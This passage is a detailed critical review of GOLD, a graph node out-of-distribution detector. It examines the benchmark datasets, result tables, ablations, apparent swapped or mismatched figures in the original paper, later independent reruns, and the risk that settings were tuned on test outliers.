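Accuracy on familiar nodes doesn't reveal any of these problems. The setting with the worst detector has the most accurate classifier, and the second most accurate setting, with a final noise of 0.005, detects outliers much less well than the default. Someone who chose the number of steps by accuracy alone would pick 1,000. GOLD's main safeguard, early stopping, also depends on this accuracy, because it ends training before the accuracy drops much. This limits how long the encoder can diverge and would stop a divergence that mixed up the classes, but it can't detect one in which all the logits rise together, or a detector that has learned the reverse ranking.

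Choosing by AUROC requires real outliers, which GOLD is meant to do without. The gap in energy at the end of each detector step and the variation in results between random seeds can both be measured with only familiar nodes and imitations. In the toy model, the ratio of each gap to the one before is 0.33 when the alternation settles, 1 when it cycles and 1.5 when it diverges, so two or three rounds are enough to tell which is happening. Neither signal shows whether real outliers fall on the right side of the threshold.

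Wang and colleagues describe their Twitch run as converged because their plots show that the energies of the familiar nodes and the outliers have separated. But the generator trains only twice in that run, which is too few rounds to tell whether the alternation settled or training stopped before it could. Training for only two rounds may also be why GOLD works as well as it does, since even the exploding version of the toy model has a sizable gap after two rounds.

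## What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues compared GOLD with 12 other detectors on five graph datasets, and it had the lowest FPR95 on four of them. Its lead over the best rival was large on Twitch and Cora but 0.03 points or less on the other two. On Arxiv, the hardest of the five datasets, GOLD misclassified four in five outliers as familiar data.

### Five datasets and fifteen tests

Each dataset provides familiar nodes and three separate sets of outliers.

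| Dataset | Nodes, and what the classifier predicts | Familiar nodes | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Users; whether they broadcast mature content | 9,498 in the German network | Spanish, French and Russian networks |
| Cora | Papers; one of 7 topics | 2,708, or 904 without the left-out topics | Altered links, altered features, left-out topics |
| Amazon-Photo | Products; one of 8 categories | 7,650, or 3,095 without the left-out categories | Altered links, altered features, left-out categories |
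| Coauthor-CS | Researchers; one of 15 fields | 18,333, or 13,290 without the left-out fields | Altered links, altered features, left-out fields |
| Arxiv | Papers; one of 40 subjects | 53,160 from before 2015 | Papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 |

Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS have no obvious outliers, so Wang and colleagues created some in three ways that Wu and colleagues had used for GNNSafe. The first keeps the features and changes the links, the second keeps the links and blends the features, and the third hides several classes during training. On Cora, the third gives three familiar topics and three outlier topics. The seventh topic is in neither group and presumably provides the training outliers for methods that use real ones.

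Only the three tests with left-out classes contain nodes from classes the classifier wasn't trained on. The other twelve are covariate shifts, in which the set of labels stays the same. For example, Spanish and German Twitch users are both classified by whether they broadcast mature content. Flagging nodes in these twelve tests is useful mainly if the classifier does badly on them.

The artificial outliers may also be easy to spot because the altered graphs have 37% fewer links than the originals on Cora and Amazon-Photo, and 43% fewer on Coauthor-CS. A score based only on a node's number of neighbours could separate the outliers from the original nodes.

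Every method in the comparison uses a two-layer graph convolutional network with 64-dimensional embeddings. Of the twelve baselines, four are general detectors (such as the softmax and energy scores), four are graph methods that train only on familiar data, and four also train on real outliers. The strongest baselines are GNNSafe and NodeSafe. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* introduced NodeSafe, which adds penalties against extreme energies. Both methods have versions that train on real outliers, GNNSafe++ and NodeSafe++.

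### Where GOLD gained

The table gives the FPR95, averaged over each dataset's three tests. Wang and colleagues had no NodeSafe results for Amazon-Photo or Coauthor-CS.

| Method | Real outliers in training | Twitch | Cora | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-CS | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | No | 76.24% | 47.38% | 2.30% | 4.28% | 87.01% |
| NodeSafe | No | 47.00% | 26.04% | – | – | 84.27% |
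| GNNSafe++ | Yes | 33.57% | 38.44% | 2.10% | 3.18% | 77.43% |
| NodeSafe++ | Yes | 3.43% | 20.20% | – | – | 75.24% |
| GOLD, autoencoder | No | 3.03% | 28.66% | 5.11% | 4.66% | 81.95% |
| GOLD, diffusion | No | 1.78% | 17.83% | 2.07% | 3.16% | 80.57% |

Wang and colleagues' headline claim is that GOLD cut FPR95 on Twitch to 1.78%, from 33.57% for GNNSafe++. In the same table, NodeSafe++ came much closer to GOLD at 3.43%, but it needed real outliers.

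The NodeSafe++ figure is in doubt. Wang and colleagues took it from the NodeSafe paper, but when three of GOLD's four authors later reran NodeSafe++ on Twitch for *What Information Matters?*, they got an AUROC of 76.79%, compared with 98.50% in the GOLD paper, and an FPR95 of 34.46%. Their new figures for GNNSafe++ were close to the old ones. So GOLD's lead on Twitch may be larger than the table suggests, or the rerun may have used poor settings for NodeSafe++.

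On Cora, GOLD had a lower FPR95 than GNNSafe on all three tests: 21.86% versus 73.15% for altered links, 14.35% versus 38.92% for altered features, and 17.28% versus 30.83% for left-out topics. Repeated runs of GOLD varied by about 2 points or less.

GOLD had little room to improve on GNNSafe on Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, where GNNSafe already accepted at most 0.51% of the outliers with altered links or features. On the left-out classes, GOLD cut FPR95 from 12.06% to 9.46% on Coauthor-CS and from 6.59% to 6.06% on Amazon-Photo, though the Amazon-Photo difference is well within the spread between runs.

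GOLD did better on Arxiv than the methods that train only on familiar data, but worse than GNNSafe++ and NodeSafe++. Fine-tuning the plain energy score on real outliers scored almost the same as GOLD, at 80.59%. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier outlier papers are especially informative when the test outliers are defined by date. They also point out that the classifier labels only about half of the familiar papers correctly, which limits what a generator can learn from its embeddings.

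The autoencoder version's AUROC on Cora may be higher than the paper reports, because its AUROC and AUPR (area under the precision–recall curve) values are probably swapped. For every other method in the main comparison, AUPR is higher than AUROC on Twitch and lower on Cora, but the autoencoder version has the opposite order on both datasets. If the values are swapped, its AUROC on Cora is 93.19% instead of 89.96%, which is higher than GNNSafe's 91.25%.

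The detection gains came with a small loss in classification accuracy on Twitch and Arxiv. GOLD correctly classified 68.49% of familiar Twitch users, compared with 70.40% for GNNSafe, and 50.59% of Arxiv papers, compared with 53.39%. On Cora, GOLD was slightly more accurate than GNNSafe.

Wang and colleagues describe the computation required as roughly double. In their measurements, the diffusion version took 1.3 to 3.7 times as long to train as GNNSafe. On Arxiv, the largest graph, it took 245 seconds and used about three times as much memory as GNNSafe. The autoencoder version trained slightly faster than GNNSafe on every dataset except Twitch, but it also used more memory.

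GOLD kept its advantage with two other kinds of graph network, achieving the lowest FPR95 on both Twitch and Cora with each. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, its FPR95 was 1.42% on Twitch and 19.63% on Cora. With MixHop, which combines information from neighbours at several distances, it was 17.98% on Twitch and 25.09% on Cora. However, GOLD's AUROC on Cora with MixHop was 91.42%, below the 92.79% of NodeSafe++.

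### What refitting the generator adds

Wang and colleagues replaced GOLD's repeatedly refitted generator with three alternatives. Two train the diffusion model only once. One of these uses a single batch of its samples, and the other draws new samples every round. The third has no generator and applies GOLD's losses to real outliers. The table compares their average AUROC, with GNNSafe as a reference.

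| Source of training outliers | Twitch | Cora | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GNNSafe) | 66.82% | 91.25% | 71.06% |
| Generator trained once, one batch | 84.59% | 89.64% | 69.76% |
| Generator trained once, new samples each round | 84.33% | 92.83% | 72.15% |
| Generator refitted each round (GOLD) | 99.46% | 95.84% | 73.90% |
| Real outliers | 97.58% | 95.59% | 78.90% |

On Twitch, drawing new samples from the generator added nothing, while refitting it added 15 points. On Cora, new samples added 3.2 points and refitting added another 3.0. On Arxiv, the gains were 2.4 and 1.8 points. So alternating between the two steps accounts for most of GOLD's advantage only on Twitch. On Cora and Arxiv, a generator trained once and sampled once did worse than no generator.

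The gain from refitting varied widely between tests. On Twitch, refitting raised AUROC from 66.52% to 99.72% on the Spanish network, but only from 95.20% to 99.08% on the French one and from 91.28% to 99.58% on the Russian one. On Cora, almost all the gain came from left-out topics, where AUROC rose from 86.76% to 95.40%. For altered links, drawing new samples from the old generator did as well as refitting (95.69% against 95.48%). The two methods also scored about the same on Arxiv papers from 2020.

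The size of the refitting effect is uncertain because the refitted generator gets more total training than the one trained once, and no control gives both the same amount. Wang and colleagues also report no spread for the alternatives. In the altered-links test on Cora, the version with a single batch classified 67.70% of the familiar nodes correctly, compared with 77.40% for GOLD, so part of its lower AUROC may come from a worse classifier.

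The version of GOLD trained on real outliers shows what the losses and the detector contribute by themselves. It beats GNNSafe++, which also trains on real outliers, by 2.2 points on Twitch, 2.6 on Cora and 4.1 on Arxiv. If both used the same outliers, the generator did not contribute to these gains.

Training on real outliers didn't always work better than training on generated ones. On Twitch, real outliers gave an FPR95 of 1.38% on the Spanish network and 1.16% on the Russian one, but 40.62% on the French one, where GOLD reached 3.77%. Real training outliers can evidently miss a kind of outlier that generated ones cover. On Arxiv, real outliers were better in every test year.

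### Removing the detector and the losses

Removing the detector network and the two losses that need it lowered AUROC from 99.46% to 77.70% on Twitch, from 95.84% to 93.43% on Cora and from 73.90% to 69.91% on Arxiv. The 69.91% on Arxiv is below GNNSafe's result.

In another set of tests, Wang and colleagues trained with each combination of the three energy losses. The table gives the AUROC.

| Energy losses in use | Twitch | Cora | Amazon-Photo |
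|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.53% | 61.14% | 64.17% |
| Two-class loss | 10.18% | 70.76% | 67.20% |
| Energy regulariser | 78.02% | 66.00% | 48.65% |
| Divergence regulariser | 69.04% | 84.39% | 97.72% |
| Two-class loss and energy regulariser | 76.88% | 34.63% | 71.15% |
| Two-class loss and divergence regulariser | 64.43% | 84.03% | 97.91% |
| Energy and divergence regularisers | 89.58% | 93.28% | 98.02% |
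| All three | 99.46% | 95.84% | 98.81% |

Two of these figures differ from the paper's printed averages because those averages don't match the individual test results. For Cora with the two-class loss and the divergence regulariser, the paper prints 94.03%, but the three tests average 84.03%. For Twitch with no energy loss, it prints 86.44%, but the three tests average 66.53%. The printed Twitch row seems to have come from Cora. Its AUROC matches that of Cora's altered-links test, and its FPR95 of 79.84% is almost exactly the value that test would need for Cora's average FPR95 to be correct.

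Elsewhere, the individual result looks wrong rather than the average. When the generator is trained once and new samples are drawn each round, the FPR95 for the Russian Twitch network is printed as 82.84%, but it would have to be 52.84% to give the printed average of 57.00%. With real outliers, the FPR95 for 2019 Arxiv papers is printed as 95.92%, which is also the AUPR for 2020 papers. A value of about 69.5% would fit the average. For the full method, the averages match the individual results throughout.

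The divergence regulariser is the most useful single loss on Cora and Amazon-Photo, as Wang and colleagues say. But some of the other low scores reflect how they ran the tests. For example, without any energy loss, AUROC for altered features on Amazon-Photo was 1.21%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. GNNSafe, which also trains only on class labels, reached 98.55% on the same test.

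The likely cause is the untrained detector network, whose random starting weights can reverse the ranking. The test without the detector supports this explanation. Training with the energy regulariser alone and scoring nodes by their raw energy gave 95.24% on Cora's altered features, while training with the same regulariser but keeping the detector gave 10.41%. On Cora's other two tests, the two versions were within 1.4 points of each other.

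Wang and colleagues instead take the low scores as evidence that outliers don't always have higher energy than familiar nodes. That can't be the whole explanation for Cora, since the raw energies ranked the nodes correctly. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the energy regulariser, as they ran it, pulled familiar nodes and outliers together, but it can't show whether the code used the bounded form or the printed one.

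The two-class loss trains the detector, so the 10.18% on Twitch must have another cause, such as the low transformed energies that GOLD's formula can give to nodes far from the boundary. All three regional tests were below 18%, so the poor result wasn't limited to one test.

### Later tests of GOLD

The 2026 paper that reran NodeSafe++ introduced a detector called TIDE, which trains a main graph network alongside two helper networks. One helper receives only the features and the other only the links. Training discourages the main network from storing information that a helper already has, and detection uses the main network's averaged energy. Like GOLD, TIDE needs no outliers. Wang and colleagues also reran GOLD on five tests, including two from Pubmed and one from Citeseer, a network of computer-science papers. The table gives the FPR95 and includes the energy model of Chen and colleagues,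 which doesn't average energies over links.

| Test | GNNSafe | Chen and colleagues | TIDE | GOLD | GOLD with TIDE's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, left-out topics | 29.55% | 31.34% | 28.84% | 21.20% | 18.86% |
| Pubmed, altered links | 47.81% | 20.07% | 12.97% | 11.57% | 5.52% |
| Pubmed, altered features | 27.62% | 1.70% | 12.53% | 6.98% | 3.80% |
| Amazon-Photo, altered features | 0.44% | 3.16% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
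| Citeseer, altered links | 74.45% | 17.49% | 38.41% | 65.98% | 44.97% |

GOLD had a lower FPR95 than TIDE on four of the five tests, and its AUROC on Cora's left-out topics was 95.36%, close to the original 95.40%. On Citeseer it did much worse than both TIDE and the method of Chen and colleagues. Adding TIDE's objective to GOLD lowered FPR95 on every test, so the pseudo-outliers are evidently no substitute for training the encoder better.

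The AUROCs in the same comparison are less reliable. For altered features on Pubmed, the paper reports an AUROC of 87.28% and an FPR95 of 6.98% for GOLD, which can't both be right. At the FPR95 threshold, 95% of familiar nodes and 93.02% of outliers are classified correctly, so at least 88.4% of the pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC can't be lower than that. The AUROC and AUPR columns are probably swapped again, in which case the AUROC would be 98.49%. For Citeseer, the printed AUROC is 78.09%, against 91.89% for TIDE. If that entry is swapped too, GOLD's AUROC is 82.12%, still about ten points below TIDE's.

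The rerun doesn't include Twitch, where GOLD's original lead was largest. TIDE's own FPR95 on Twitch was 46.60%, so GOLD's 1.78% would still be far better if a rerun reproduced it.

An independent group, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), found much weaker results. In *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, they tested GOLD on four networks whose nodes have text and on two Amazon product networks. In each network, they left out two classes and trained on half of the remaining nodes. The table gives the share of outliers that each method rejected, with the standard deviation over five runs.

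| Network | GNNSafe | NodeSafe | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.92% ± 9.28 | 80.63% ± 4.76 | 66.54% ± 2.84 |
| Citeseer | 36.18% ± 5.08 | 53.81% ± 4.43 | 37.75% ± 6.39 |
| WikiCS | 73.29% ± 13.91 | 42.99% ± 3.31 | 32.83% ± 14.98 |
| DBLP | 47.25% ± 2.34 | 42.50% ± 3.33 | 43.68% ± 1.44 |
| Amazon-Computer | 42.66% ± 4.21 | 66.64% ± 2.47 | 32.74% ± 10.86 |
| Amazon-Photo | 12.85% ± 5.68 | 48.09% ± 3.39 | 3.50% ± 1.32 |

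Unlike AUROCs, these scores depend on the threshold. A detector that rejected every node would score 100%, but it would also wrongly reject every familiar node. If the threshold accepted 95% of familiar nodes, a score of 66.54% would correspond to an FPR95 of 33.46%. Ma and colleagues do not state how they tuned GNNSafe, NodeSafe and GOLD or set their thresholds. Their validation data contained outliers, so they could have used those outliers for both.

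The threshold alone probably doesn't explain GOLD's poor results. On WikiCS, GOLD rejected fewer outliers than GNNSafe and also labelled fewer familiar nodes correctly (73.60% against 83.56%). On outliers and familiar nodes combined, GOLD was more accurate than GNNSafe only on Cora. The node features also differ from those in the original benchmark, because a language model produced them from the nodes' text. Settings that suit one kind of feature may not suit another.

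*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (Xu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with GNNSafe, GNNSafe++ and four others on the same five datasets, but does not test GOLD. A direct comparison with GOLD on Twitch, by a group that did not develop it, would be especially useful.

### How the settings were chosen

Wang and colleagues tuned most of GOLD's settings separately for each dataset. They chose each of the three loss weights from six values, which gives 216 combinations. The nine pairs of margins they tried for Twitch raise that to 1,944, before counting the epochs, noise steps and network sizes. The paper lists these ranges but not the data they used to choose among them.

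The number of noise steps matters most on Twitch, where 1,000 steps gave the worst detector but the highest accuracy on familiar nodes. Wang and colleagues therefore can't have chosen 600 steps on accuracy alone. They may have used the energy gap between familiar nodes and pseudo-outliers, the test outliers, or something else. If they used the test outliers, we learn from the 1.78% that a good setting exists, but little about whether someone without outliers could find it.

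On Cora, the tests with altered links and altered features use the same familiar graph. GOLD trains only on familiar data, so one trained model could serve both tests. Yet the version with a single batch of samples classified 67.70% of familiar nodes correctly in one test and 76.50% in the other. Chance or early stopping could explain the difference, but so could separate settings for each kind of outlier, which would let the test outliers influence the model even though it never trained on them.

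Choosing settings by their test results inflates scores even when no setting is better than the others. Suppose 216 settings are equally good, and their measured AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of them will then score about 2.8 points above average, which is similar to GOLD's gain over GNNSafe on Arxiv. The gain on Twitch is much too large to explain this way, unless scores there vary far more from run to run than the reported 0.09 points.

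The datasets already allow a fairer procedure, which is to choose the settings on Cora's altered links and features and then test once on the left-out topics.

### Images, text and other graphs

All these experiments classify nodes in graphs. Wang and colleagues expect GOLD to work for classifying whole graphs too, but have not tested it.

Every version of GOLD in the experiments averages energies over links, so the results don't show how well the two-step scheme would work on independent inputs such as photographs. This averaging can help a lot even without a generator. On Twitch, it raised the AUROC of the plain energy score from 51.24% to 66.82%, about twice the gain on Cora.

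GOLD's averaging step may also fail on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. Chen and colleagues found that node outlier detectors designed for graphs did worse on such graphs than methods that ignore links, and they blame the same averaging step. They note that earlier work tested these detectors only on graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike.

Ma and colleagues' results are the closest evidence on text, because their node features come from a language model. The results are not encouraging, but the classifier was a graph network, and a text classifier would have a different encoder and no links between examples.

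An image test would need few changes to the method. The generator works on plain vectors, so researchers could train it on the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 classifier, leave out the averaging, and compare the result with VOS and NPOS.
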